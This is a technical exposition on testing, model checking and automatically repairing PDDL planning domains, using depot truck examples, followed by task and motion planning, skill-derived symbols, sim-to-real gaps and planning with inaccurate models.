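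Shrinah and colleagues describe two situations in which a reference model is available. Researchers who evaluate a program that learns models can start from a handwritten model, generate example plans with it, and compare the learned model with the original. Someone who rewrites a model to make planning faster can compare it with the old version. In both cases, a proof of equivalence justifies trusting the new model as much as the reference. Years of use, with records of where its plans failed, are a good reason to rely on an old depot model. But if that model has no fluent for fuel, an equivalent model won't track fuel either. The first model of a new depot has no reference to compare with.

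### Coverage, cost and missed errors

Testing and model checking cover different things, because a test runs the real planner and a model checker replaces it with its own search. The tests of Remote Agent exposed 57 engine bugs and 52 interface bugs, which no check of the domain model alone could have found. They also exposed cases where the planner ran out of time. A model checker can prove that a plan exists, but not that a particular planner will find it within the time limit. However, a few hundred tests leave almost all of the 30 billion combinations untried, while a complete search covers every reachable state of the translated model.

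| | Testing the planner | Model checking the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Selected inputs, run on the real planner | All reachable states for one initial state, if the search finishes |
| Main cost | People's time to update cases and explain failures | Translating the model, then memory and computing time |
| Errors it misses | Rare combinations and values outside the tested range | Errors in the planner, and anything the translation omits |
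| Result if it finds nothing | Evidence that grows with coverage | A proof for the translated model, or strong evidence if the search was incomplete |

Translating a model by hand can take a lot of work. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues needed about 12 person-weeks to write a simplified version of Remote Agent's executive, which is a program rather than a domain model, for Spin and one week to check it. An automatic translator removes most of this work for later models, but somebody has to build it and make sure that it preserves the meaning. Testing requires repeated effort. The Remote Agent team repeated its planner tests for six software releases, and every change to the model could require changes to the test cases.

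Neither method can find a violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down. But writing the requirements can reveal errors before a program checks anything. Suppose the depot manager asks that the truck never run out of fuel. Someone who tries to state this as a property of the delivery model will find no fluent for the fuel tank, so the modeller has to add one.

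## Repairing a model from plans that should and should not work

A failed test or a counterexample shows that a model is wrong, but the modeller still has to work out which line of the file to change. Repair programs propose the change using plans with known outcomes, much as programmers debug code with test cases. The corrected model must accept the plans that should work (positive plans) and reject those that should not (negative plans).

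### The repair problem

Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, define the repair problem for plans that should work and plans that should not. An *edit* adds or removes one predicate in an action schema. It can change the conditions that must be true, the conditions that must be false, the add effects or the delete effects. An edit may use only the action's parameters, so an edit to `drive` can mention the truck and the two places but not a package.

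The input is a model $M$, some positive plans, and some negative plans with the number of the step at which each one failed. Let $M'$ be the model after a set of edits. The set is a repair if

- every positive plan is valid in $M'$,
- in every negative plan, the step that failed in the world is the first impossible step in $M'$.

The program looks for a repair with the fewest edits, to preserve as much of the modeller's work as possible. Someone usually knows which step fails if a robot has tried the plan, or if a motion planner has found no path for one of the plan's movements.

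### The hitting-set algorithm

Lin and colleagues adapt a method that Raymond Reiter, who also devised the successor state axioms, published in 1987 for diagnosing faulty devices. The algorithm starts with no edits and repeats these steps:

1. Apply the current edits to the original model and run every test plan.
2. If all the plans behave as observed, stop and return the edits.
3. For each plan that doesn't, compute a *conflict*, a set of edits of which the repair must contain at least one.
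4. Find a *minimum hitting set* of all the conflicts so far, which is the smallest set of edits that includes at least one from each conflict. Make these the current edits.

When a positive plan fails, some step has a precondition $f$ that is false. The conflict then contains the removal of this precondition, the removal of the delete effect that last made $f$ false, and every edit that makes an earlier step add $f$. It excludes edits to steps before that deletion, because the deletion would make $f$ false again.

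A model can fail to match a negative plan in two ways. If a step before the recorded failure has become impossible, the algorithm treats the steps before the failure as a positive plan. If the step that should fail is still possible, the conflict contains every edit that could make one of that step's preconditions false or add a precondition to it.

One edit can also undo another, so a conflict may be conditional: if the repair contains certain edits, it must also contain at least one of certain others.

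Every repair must include an edit from each conflict that applies to it, so no repair can be smaller than the minimum hitting set. The first hitting set that passes all the tests is therefore a minimum repair.

### Repairing the truck

We can apply this to the model in which `drive` lacks its delete effect. The negative plan is the six-action plan that fails at step 3, the drive from D to B. The positive plan is the original eight-action plan.

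In the first round, no edits have been applied yet. The positive plan already passes, but step 3 of the negative plan is still possible. Step 3 requires T to be at D and a road to lead from D to B. An edit could make step 1, the drive from D to A, delete "T at D". No edit could make step 2 do so, because it loads P1 at A and an edit to `load` can't mention D. No edit could make either step delete the road from D to B. The other candidate edits add preconditions to `drive`, which brings the total to 11 candidates.

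| Edit to `drive` | Result for the negative plan | Survives? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `(at ?t ?from)` | Step 3 fails, as observed | Yes |
| Require `(at ?t ?to)` | Step 1 fails, because the truck isn't at A yet | No |
| Require `(road ?from ?from)` or `(road ?to ?to)` | Step 1 fails, because no road leads from a place to itself | No |
| Forbid `(at ?t ?from)` or `(road ?from ?to)` | Step 1 fails, because `drive` now contradicts itself | No |
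| Forbid `(road ?to ?from)` | Step 1 fails, because the roads are two-way | No |
| Require `(road ?to ?from)` | Step 3 is still possible, because the roads are two-way | No |
| Forbid `(at ?t ?to)` | Step 3 is still possible, because the truck isn't at B | No |
| Forbid `(road ?from ?from)` or `(road ?to ?to)` | Step 3 is still possible, because there are no such roads | No |

The eight-action plan also remains valid after the first edit, so the algorithm returns exactly the effect that the modeller forgot. It may try some of the other ten edits first, since each is a hitting set of size one at the start. Each wrong choice produces a new conflict that rules out that edit as a complete repair.

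The conflict includes the edits in the last three rows because some of them could block step 3 when combined with a second edit. For example, `drive` could require `(road ?from ?from)` to be false and also add it as an effect. A truck could then leave each place only once. The negative plan would fail, as it should, but the positive plan would fail too, at step 5, when the truck leaves D for the second time.

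If the crew had recorded only that the six-action plan failed, and not the step where it failed, the six edits that make step 1 fail would also fit the negative plan, because a truck that never leaves the depot can't deliver anything. Only the positive plan would then rule them out.

### Complexity and running time

Lin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a repair with at most $k$ edits exists is NP-complete for *grounded* models, whose actions have no variables. A program can therefore check a proposed repair quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

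The problem is hard even without positive plans, because a repair program could solve any hitting-set problem. Suppose we want a small set that contains an element of each of the sets $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$. We create one fact for each element, and an action with no preconditions that achieves the goal. For each $\gamma_i$ we create a planning problem in which all these facts are true at the start except those in $\gamma_i$. We require the one-step plan to fail in every problem. The only way to make it fail in problem $i$ is to add a fact from $\gamma_i$ to the action's preconditions, so the smallest repair is a minimum hitting set.

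For models with variables, the problem is at least as hard, and its exact complexity is unknown. According to Bercher and colleagues, making an unsolvable planning problem solvable without any plan to start from is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher (2026) let the modeller describe the wanted and unwanted plans in temporal logic instead of listing them. The complexity then ranges from NP to PSPACE, depending on how expressive the descriptions are.

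Typical repairs are still fast. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) tested an earlier version of the hitting-set method, for positive plans, on 5,460 pairs of a damaged domain and a plan, and reported that all but one took less than half a second. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) reran that version on 4,655 of these pairs with less memory, and it exceeded 60 seconds on 32. The 2026 paper's own method, which uses a general constraint solver, exceeded the limit on only seven but was slower on 88% of the problems. It also accepts plans with gaps, such as "load some package at A", but so far handles only one positive plan at a time and no negative plans. With negative plans, the hitting-set method repaired almost all of its test domains within 100 seconds.

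### How often a repair finds the real error

To measure this, Lin and colleagues (2025) added errors to 15 benchmark domains. In each domain, they picked a fifth of the action schemas at random and gave each one an error that permits too much, such as a missing precondition. They then picked a fifth of the schemas again and added errors that permit too little. A planner searched for plans that are valid in either the original domain or the altered one, but not both, and these served as the positive and negative plans.

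Let $G$ be the edits that would undo the planted errors and $P$ the edits in the computed repair. The two usual measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

Precision is the share of the proposed edits that are right, and recall is the share of the errors that the repair corrects. Adding negative plans to the positive ones improved recall in 14 of the 15 domains and raised its average from 0.26 to 0.44. Average precision hardly changed, going from 0.70 to 0.67. In the table Lin and colleagues report, precision rose in five domains and fell in seven, although they write that it rose in more than half. They suspect that random choices by the hitting-set solver explain the lower values.

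In three other domains with errors introduced by hand, the method found every error. With positive plans alone, it made no edits in two of them, because the errors only made those models too permissive, so they already accepted every positive plan.

The repairs in the main experiment made every test plan behave as observed, but on average they left more than half of the planted errors in place. Some errors never affected a test plan. In other cases, a different edit had the same effect on the plans as correcting the error.

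### Several repairs for the same plans

Suppose the modeller again forgets that the depot gate closes behind the truck. In the model, `drive` requires `(gate-open)`, which is true at the start, but never deletes it. This time the real gate closes after every drive, whether the truck is leaving or returning. The driver can open it with a remote control, which the model includes as an action `open-gate` without preconditions.

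The eight-action plan is now a negative plan that fails at step 3. An eleven-action plan, which opens the gate before every drive except the first, is a positive plan. Two single edits fit both plans:

- `drive` deletes `(gate-open)`, which is true.
- `load` deletes `(gate-open)`, which is false.

The second edit works because the driver loads P1 between leaving the depot and returning to it. Each repair takes one edit, so the algorithm may return either.

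If it returns the false one, the shortest plan in the repaired model has ten actions, because the model requires the driver to open the gate only after each loading. In the world, no plan with fewer than eleven actions works. An optimal planner will therefore return another negative plan, for example one that fails at step 6 because the gate is closed when the truck is due to leave for B.

That failure also resolves the ambiguity. If the modeller adds the new plan and its failing step to the tests, changing `drive` is the only single edit left. The modeller can also resolve the ambiguity without waiting for a truck to get stuck. A planner can search for a plan that is valid under one repair and invalid under the other, as Lin and colleagues did to generate their test plans, and somebody at the depot can then say whether it would work.

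The true repair can also be larger than the minimum. Suppose the modeller copied the faulty `drive` schema to create a `tow` action, so both lack their delete effects and the true repair has two edits. If no test plan includes towing, the smallest repair corrects `drive` and leaves `tow` unchanged. Bercher and colleagues add that a repair which admits one plan may exclude others that used to work. They note that most methods minimise the number of edits because it is easy to compute, although the result may not be the model the modeller wants.

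No choice of edits can repair a model that lacks a necessary predicate. Suppose we use the correct model without a load limit, but the crew refuses to load P2 while P1 is still on board. Loading P2 at B must then be possible in the original eight-action plan and impossible in the variant that keeps P1 in the truck. Here the preconditions of `load` can mention only P2, T and B. All the facts about these three are the same in both plans, however we edit the earlier actions, so no repair exists. The algorithm of Lin and colleagues doesn't stop in such a case.

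If the modeller declares a predicate `(loaded ?t)`, three edits are enough to repair the model. `load` gets a precondition that `(loaded ?t)` is false and an effect that makes it true, and `unload` gets an effect that makes it false. Bercher and colleagues mention one method, by Guanqi Chen and colleagues, that can invent predicates itself. It uses a language model to work out why a plan failed.

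### Repairing a problem that has no plan

When the planner finds no plan, the modeller may not know one either. *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects*, by Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, handles this case by turning the repair into a planning problem. After each action, the planner may add a missing effect to that action, with a penalty for each addition. The finished plan contains the original actions and the repairs that made it possible.

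One of their examples comes from Barman, where a robot mixes drinks. If the modeller omits the effect that cleaning a glass makes it clean, the robot can't reuse a glass, and some tasks become unsolvable. Marking the glass as clean in the initial state doesn't help, because it gets dirty again. The repair adds the missing effect to the cleaning action.

Without suitable costs, the lowest-cost repair would often be to make some action achieve the goal directly. Gragera and colleagues therefore assign a cost of 30 to the first effect added to an action, at least 250 to any further effect added to the same action, and an extra 150 when an added effect achieves a goal. They found these values by trial and error and used them for all domains.

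The tests covered 278 problems from seven domains, with one to four missing effects each and a limit of 30 minutes. An optimal planner solved 55% of the repair problems, and a planner that doesn't guarantee optimal solutions solved 90%. The repairs were almost perfect in a transport domain, but average recall never exceeded 0.4 in Goldminer. Goldminer's goal is a single fact without parameters, and adding that fact as an effect usually gave the lowest total penalty, even with the extra penalty for doing so.

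The method assumes that the correct problem has a solution. Suppose the driver has no remote control and nobody else can open the gate. Then a model without `open-gate` is correct, and the planner is right to report that no plan exists. The method could still wrongly change the model by making `load` open the gate.

A repair for one problem may be wrong for others. Gragera and Muise (2024), in *One Repair to Rule Them All*, reduce this risk by looking for a single repair that makes a set of problems solvable. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, in *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair*, consider the case where someone has observed actions but has no complete plan.

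### Language models as repairers

A hitting-set solver doesn't use the names in a PDDL file, so it doesn't favor "driving closes the gate" over "loading closes the gate". Most people would immediately choose the first, and a language model might too.

In 2024, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues tested this idea in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, with edits to the initial state instead of the actions. They distinguished *sound* edits, which make the problem solvable, from *reasonable* ones, which are also plausible in the world. For example, a new bus service is reasonable between neighbouring cities but not between distant ones. GPT-4 gave sound edits for 399 of 564 unsolvable problems, and 136 of these were reasonable.

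In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested 15 newer and older language models on 12 of the domains that Lin and colleagues had damaged. All but one were open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one setting the language model received only the damaged domain, and in the other it also received the test plans. The table compares the hitting-set method with the language models' best results.

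| Repairer | Received the test plans? | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting-set method | Yes | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, high reasoning effort | No | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning effort | Yes | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 92% |

The $F_1$ score measures how closely the repair matches the planted errors. It is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only if both are. The last column shows how many of the known plans behave correctly in the repaired model. The hitting-set method passes every test because it stops only when all the known plans behave correctly.

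A repair can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a domain has five errors and a language model corrects four without adding any wrong edits. Precision is 1, recall 0.8 and $F_1$ 0.89. If the remaining error makes driving impossible, every positive plan that requires driving still fails. Something similar may have happened on the card game Thoughtful, where GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed only 6% of the tests in the settings shown, which corresponds to one of the domain's 17 plans.

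Giving the language models the test plans didn't reliably help. With default reasoning effort, GLM 5.2's $F_1$ score fell from 0.85 to 0.78. The plans can be very long, and some models ran out of space for their input.

The score of 0.87 may also be too optimistic for a new depot. The benchmark domains and their corrections are public, so the language models may have seen them during training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher also left out a domain with deliberately misleading names, which would have given a language model little help. Names help with typical errors, but the most plausible repair would be wrong at an unusual depot where, for example, a safety system closes the gate during loading.

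Language models have improved quickly at this task, however. Without the test plans and at default effort, the best model from 2025 scored 0.53 and the best from 2026 scored 0.85. The comparison didn't include the strongest closed models. Its only closed model was GPT-4o, from 2024.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend combining the two approaches, so that a language model ranks the plausible edits and a symbolic program guarantees that the repair passes every test. The combination can fail if the symbolic search is too slow. When Caglar and colleagues had a search program propose edits and GPT-4 choose among them, they got 78 reasonable repairs for the unsolvable problems instead of 136, because the search often reached its limit before finding any. Checking a finished repair against the test plans takes much less work than searching for one, and a modeller can do it whichever program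 proposed the edits.

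## Comparing symbolic actions with what a robot can do

A repaired model can still permit actions that a robot's arm can't carry out, because its predicates usually leave out shapes and distances. *Task and motion planning* adds this geometry. A symbolic planner chooses the actions, and a motion planner finds the movements for each one.

The motion planner searches the robot's *configuration space*, which has one dimension for each joint the robot can control, for a continuous, collision-free path from the current configuration to a target. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, that there are also decisions to make between symbolic actions and motions, such as how to grasp an object and where to put it down. These choices have real-number values, so there are infinitely many options, and they determine which movements are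 possible.

### A cup behind a box

Suppose a robot has to take a cup from a cupboard. A simple action for this is:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?o - item ?s - surface)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (on ?o ?s))
  :effect (and (holding ?o) (not (hand-empty)) (not (on ?o ?s))))
```

The robot's hand is empty, and a cup and a box are both on the shelf. The goal is to hold the cup, so the plan is a single `pick` action that takes the cup from the shelf. Both preconditions are true, and a validator accepts the plan.

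The cupboard shelf is 40 cm wide with a wall on each side. The cup is at the back, and the box in front of it is 26 cm wide and almost as tall as the cupboard. If the box is in the middle, it leaves a gap of 7 cm on each side. The robot's arm is 10 cm wide, so it can't reach the cup. If the box is against the left wall, the gap on the right is 14 cm and the arm can reach past. The symbolic state is the same in both cases, so checking the preconditions gives the same result.

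A more accurate `pick` would take the grasp and the arm's path as parameters and require the path to be free of obstacles. Ordinary planners can't handle such parameters because they need a finite list of actions. Listing a finite sample of their values in advance isn't practical either. *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer* (Srivastava, Fang and colleagues, 2014) calculates that a flat world with five objects and ten sample points along each axis already needs almost 50,000 facts about what obstructs what. For one arm and the base of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, the number is about $10^{11}$.

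### Downward refinement

The simplest way to combine the two planners is to find a symbolic plan first and then look for movements that carry it out. This is safe if the symbolic model has the *downward refinement property*. Bacchus and Yang (1991) define this property in *The Downward Refinement Property* to mean that whenever a detailed solution exists, every abstract solution can be worked out into a detailed one without changing the abstract solution.

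If working out the details means only choosing grasps and paths, as it usually does in task and motion planning, the cup plan has no detailed version. Bacchus and Yang also allow extra actions between the abstract ones, so in their setting a program could make the plan work by moving the box first. Under either definition, the property often fails in manipulation. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a plan to put three objects into a box that is too small for them. In another of their examples, only one grasp gets an object off a shelf, but placing it on the stove requires a different grasp, and there is nowhere to put the object down and grasp it again.

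Shakey, one of the first robots to use symbolic planning, relied on this property. It planned which rooms to visit and then how to move, and could not look for a different symbolic plan if the movements were impossible.

Ignoring geometry, like leaving out any other precondition, allows some plans that the robot can't carry out, though it doesn't rule out any that work. For example, if a plan has 20 movements and each has an independent 95% chance of being possible, the whole plan has only a 36% chance of being possible.

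A program can try other symbolic plans until one works, but this may take so long that planning in two stages is no longer worthwhile. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang analyse the search time in terms of the probability $p$ that a solution at one level can be refined to the next. The downward refinement property corresponds to $p = 1$. In their experiments with earlier planners, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract solutions could be refined, and otherwise sometimes made it less efficient. In manipulation, the failures are also not independent. Every plan that starts by picking up the cup fails because of the same box, so trying more of them is pointless unless the symbolic planner has information about the box.

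### Returning a motion failure as a fact

Srivastava and colleagues supply that information with a program that sits between an ordinary symbolic planner and an ordinary motion planner. They add a precondition to `pick` that no object obstructs it. In a simplified form this is

```
(forall (?x - item) (not (obstructs ?x ?o)))
```

At the start, no `obstructs` facts are listed, so the planner treats every object as reachable. It also uses names such as "a grasping pose for the cup" instead of coordinates. For the cup, the method works as follows:

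1. The symbolic planner returns the plan to pick up the cup.
2. The program in between tries different coordinates for the grasping pose and asks the motion planner for a collision-free path to each. It finds none.
3. It chooses one of these poses, asks for a path that may pass through movable objects, and notes that the path hits the box. It adds the fact that the box obstructs the cup.
4. The symbolic planner starts again from the corrected state and returns a longer plan: pick up the box, put it on the table, pick up the cup. The motion planner then finds a path for each step.

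This corrects the state and leaves the action schema unchanged. If the schema had no `obstructs` precondition, the failed step could instead serve as a negative plan for Lin and colleagues' repair method.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds a solution if one exists, under three conditions. First, no action leads to a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. Second, actions can remove obstructions but never create them (more generally, actions may change geometric facts only in the direction that preconditions and goals require). Third, the pose sampler and the motion planner together find any existing solution with a probability that approaches one as they run longer.

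Putting a box down on a crowded table can create a new obstruction, which breaks the second condition. The method still often worked in simulated tests where a robot had to pick up one object from a cluttered table with no free area set aside for the others. With 15 objects on the table, it solved all 100 random problems within ten minutes. It solved 90% with 25 objects and 63% with 40. The researchers also had a real PR2 robot lay a dinner table, but they give no success rate for it.

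### What each family of planners can guarantee

Garrett and colleagues group the methods by whether they choose the actions or the numbers first. They call a sequence of actions whose numbers have not yet been chosen a *plan skeleton*.

| Approach | How it works | Why it may miss a plan that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing first | Finds a plan skeleton, then looks for grasps, poses and paths that fit it; if this fails, tries another skeleton | It may give up on a good skeleton too early, or never try another one, like Shakey |
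| Satisfaction first | Samples many grasps and poses, checks which fit together, then runs an ordinary planner on this finite set | The sample may lack the one grasp that works |
| Interleaved | Chooses numbers or checks movements while it builds the plan, and drops partial plans that seem impossible | It may not return to a partial plan that needed more samples |

Sequencing first suits problems in which symbolic planning is fast and most plan skeletons are feasible. Satisfaction first is better when sampling takes little compute and many skeletons would fail.

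A complete plan from any of these methods satisfies all the geometric constraints that the method checked. The plan certificate then covers shapes and positions as well as symbolic facts, but it still depends on the geometric model being right. If the model places the box 3 cm too far to the left, the planned path may run into the real box.

Failure to find a plan usually doesn't prove that none exists. Exact algorithms could in principle settle the question, but practical methods use sampling or numerical optimisation instead. Many sampling methods are *probabilistically complete*, meaning the chance of missing an existing solution approaches zero as the running time grows. The guarantee holds only if there is some room for error around the solution, and it gives no time limit within which the method must succeed. It also depends on how the samples are chosen. A position and orientation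 chosen at random in three-dimensional space has zero probability of leaving a cup standing exactly on a shelf, so a program has to sample resting positions directly. Numerical optimisation can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but still violates a constraint.

The learned fact that the box obstructs the cup may be false, because the motion planner may have missed a narrow path. Such an error can rule out a working plan, just as an unnecessary precondition can. To limit this problem, Srivastava and colleagues delete the learned facts after a certain number of failed attempts and start again with new samples.

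### Symbols that fit the robot's skills

The predicate `on` is a poor guide for the robot because a person chose it without considering what the arm can do. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) instead start with the robot's skills, such as a motor program for picking up a bottle, and use them to derive the symbols a planner needs.

In their definition, a symbol is a name for a set of physical states. Each skill $o$ has an *initiation set* $I_o$, which contains the states from which the robot can run it. The *image* $\mathrm{Im}(Z, o)$ is the set of all states in which the robot might end up after running $o$ from some state in $Z$. To check a plan $o_1, \dots, o_n$ that starts somewhere in $Z_0$, we compute

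$$Z_i = \mathrm{Im}(Z_{i-1}, o_i)$$

for each step. The robot is certain to be able to run the whole plan if and only if $Z_{i-1} \subseteq I_{o_i}$ for every $i$. This is the plan validator's procedure, with sets of physical states in place of lists of facts.

In the cupboard example, the description "hand empty, cup on shelf, box on shelf" covers some states in which the box blocks the arm. The robot can't pick up the cup from those states, so they are outside the skill's initiation set and the description is inadequate. A symbol that names exactly the initiation set is adequate by construction, because it is true only in states from which the skill can run.

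The same applies to effects. Suppose a skill for putting down a cup leaves it between 10 and 30 cm from the edge of the shelf, but the skill for picking it up works only up to 25 cm. The robot then may not be able to pick the cup up again. If the modeller improves the first skill so that it always leaves the cup between 10 and 20 cm from the edge, the second skill works at every position where the cup could be, and the plan is safe.

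A skill's image, the set of states it can end in from a given set of starting states, can be very complicated. It is simple for skills that always end in the same set of states wherever they start. A planner then only has to check whether that set, called the *effect set*, lies inside the initiation set of the next skill. Walking through the door in front of you isn't such a skill, because the result depends on which door it is. Konidaris and colleagues would split it into a separate skill for each door. Other skills change only some variables, such as the position of one cup, and Konidaris and colleagues can construct a PDDL model from skills of this kind.

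The proof assumes that the sets are known exactly, but a robot has to learn them from trials and may wrongly include a state in which the skill fails. Requiring certainty is also very strict. If the cup slips once in 1,000 attempts, the image of picking it up includes a cup on the floor, and no plan that needs the cup afterwards counts as feasible. Konidaris and colleagues therefore also give a version that uses probability distributions instead of sets and computes a plan's chance of success. In the first version of the example, if the cup is equally likely to end up anywhere between 10 and 30 cm from the edge, the robot has a 75% chance of picking it up again.

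They also tested the approach on a physical robot, which learned its symbols from camera data, map locations and joint angles. One symbol meant that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know before reaching for a bottle inside.

### Contact, friction and perception

A collision-free path doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed. Garrett and colleagues restrict their survey to problems in which the outcome of each action is certain, the state is completely known, and all objects are rigid with known shapes. When a real robot acts, objects can slip or bend, and the camera's estimates of their positions can be wrong. Things can also change without the robot doing anything, and the effects of its actions can take time.

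Researchers can measure some of these gaps by running the same task in a simulator and on hardware. A simulator models forces and friction, so it is usually more detailed than a PDDL file, but its results can also be wrong.

*ARMFUL* (2026) presents a robot that lifts large objects by squeezing them with its whole arm. It succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, ten with each of ten objects. The researchers then placed each object at the same position in a simulator and replayed the robot's recorded movements, which succeeded 76 times. Any perception error was already part of those movements, so it can't explain the difference. Two heavy, smooth objects slipped out of the real arm, and others bent or had moving parts, which a simulator with rigid bodies can't reproduce. The difference of six in 100 trials could be partly chance, though, and success rates for individual objects ranged from three in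 ten to ten in ten.

The gap was clearer in *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which compared learned control programs and an AI agent on paired simulated and real attempts. All of them did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs, only the simulated attempt succeeded, and these correspond to negative plans. In another ten, only the real attempt succeeded, and these correspond to positive plans that a model wrongly rejects. One control program put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot pushed it away. A PDDL action for putting something into a bin would have the same flaw, because it treats the bin as fixed.

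*SO-101 Bench* recommends treating success rates in simulation as an upper limit on real performance, which is reasonable for its tests but not a general rule. In *No Need to Look!* (2025), a robot arm that located and grasped objects by touch alone did slightly better in reality than in simulation. With two objects on the table, it removed 89% of them in reality and 85.5% in simulation. With three, it removed 88% and 81.5%.

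A robot can succeed about as often in the real world as in simulation but fail for different reasons. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025) tested a two-armed robot that had to push a box, lift it and put it on a shelf. The real robot succeeded 73% of the time. Nearly a fifth of its attempts failed during the push, because the real box was slim and light and the arms tipped it over. Pushing failures were much less common in simulation, but failures from dropping the box were more common.

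Other experiments identify which part of the system failed. *TiPToP* (2026) traces failures over 173 trials of a task and motion planner that gets its information about objects from vision models, and identifies grasping as a main weakness. In *SIMPACT* (2025), a robot tries out actions in a simulator built from a camera image, with a vision-language model estimating physical properties such as friction. The most common failure was finding no workable sequence of actions, but some sequences worked in the simulator and then failed on the robot.

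Perception errors can make a correct plan fail. *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026) reports tests in which a language model chose the actions for a Tiago robot. All the failures on the real robot came from motion planning and camera calibration, not from the choice of actions. For instance, someone had to correct the robot's position by hand before it could grasp a can. The tests on the real robot covered only picking up objects, so they provide no evidence about putting them down.

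Putting objects down may be the harder part. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) classified the failures of robot programs on tasks such as hanging up tools and plugging in a USB-C cable. Misplaced objects accounted for 49% of all failures, and in 93% of those the program finished without reporting an error. A planner that updates its state from an action's listed effects would record such an object as correctly placed, unless a monitor checks the result.

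### Changes the robot doesn't cause, and delays

In classical PDDL, an action's effects are complete before the next action begins, and nothing else changes. Suppose `turn-on-tap` has the effect that the jug under the tap is full. A plan to turn on the tap and then pick up the jug is valid, but the robot will pick up an almost empty jug. If the robot instead leaves the jug under the running tap, the jug will overflow, although no action in the plan has that effect.

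Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, describe such changes as *exogenous processes*, which run by themselves once their conditions hold. Each process has conditions that start it, conditions that must remain true while it runs, and effects that follow after a random delay. For the jug, the tap has to be on and the jug under it, both must stay that way, and after a while the jug is full. The robot can start the process, chop vegetables in the meantime, or simply wait until something changes. (An extension of PDDL, called PDDL+, can also describe processes, but somebody has to write them.)

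The method also weakens the rule that unlisted facts stay the same. Each fact tends to persist, but an active process can overcome that tendency, and the program learns the tendency's strength from data. The program gets the robot's own actions in advance and learns the processes from one or two demonstrations and its own attempts. A language model proposes conditions, and a statistical score favours simple processes that fit the observations.

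Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, with 50 new tasks in each and five training runs. It solved nearly all the tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or blowing a ball through a maze with fans, and over 80% of those that involved boiling water or growing plants. They didn't test it on a physical robot, so the results don't account for problems such as slipping objects or faulty cameras.

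The delays were essential. With a handwritten model that had the right conditions and effects but gave every process the same delay, the planner solved almost no tasks. In the domino environment, it wrongly classified most tasks as impossible.

The learned model of boiling water also left out one cause of spills. Water spills if the tap is on with no jug under it or with a full jug under it, but the program learned only the first case. A plan that leaves a full jug under a running tap therefore spills water in the environment but not in the model, which partly explains why the method didn't solve every boiling task.

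### Avoiding the regions where the model is wrong

A robot can sometimes finish its task without a correct model. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, a method that records where the model has been wrong and plans around those places without trying to learn the right predictions. This can be an advantage if the model is a complex simulator that nobody can correct while the robot is working.

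After every action, CMAX compares the new state with the prediction. If they differ, it adds the pair of state and action to a set $\mathcal{X}_t$ of known errors. It then plans again with the same predictions but a different cost,

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \begin{cases} |S| & \text{if } (s,a) \in \mathcal{X}_t, \\ c(s,a) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and each ordinary action costs at most 1. A path that never repeats a state has fewer than $|S|$ actions, so it costs less than a single known error. The planner therefore avoids known errors whenever it can.

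Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the goal in at most $|S|^2$ steps. The main condition is that the model always contains a path from the current state to the goal that avoids all errors the robot has discovered, though the path may contain undiscovered ones. The proof also requires that actions are deterministic, that the goal can be reached from every state in the real world, and that the initial estimates of the remaining cost are consistent and never too high.

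If the planner can search the whole state space before each action, the robot reaches the goal in at most $|S|(|\mathcal{X}|+1)$ steps, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all errors in the model. As long as every prediction is right, the robot follows an optimal path and never returns to a state. Within $|S|$ steps it therefore either reaches the goal or discovers a new error, which can happen at most $|\mathcal{X}|$ times.

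In one demonstration, a PR2 had to carry a dumbbell past an obstacle, but its model treated the dumbbell as light. The planned path went over the obstacle, and the arm couldn't lift the dumbbell that high. CMAX marked the upward movements as errors and found a path behind the obstacle. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light wooden block. In another demonstration, one of the PR2's shoulder joints didn't work, and the robot used its other joints to reach the target in 13 steps instead of 10. These are single runs, so they show that the method can work on hardware but not how often it does.

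In simulation, a gripper had to push a cube around obstacles missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, and a planner with the correct model succeeded in 17. Two methods that tried to learn the correct predictions succeeded in three and ten. CMAX did badly when most of the model was wrong. On a grid where 80% of the cells were icy and the model contained no ice, it needed 2,869 steps on average, while a method that learned without a model needed 996.

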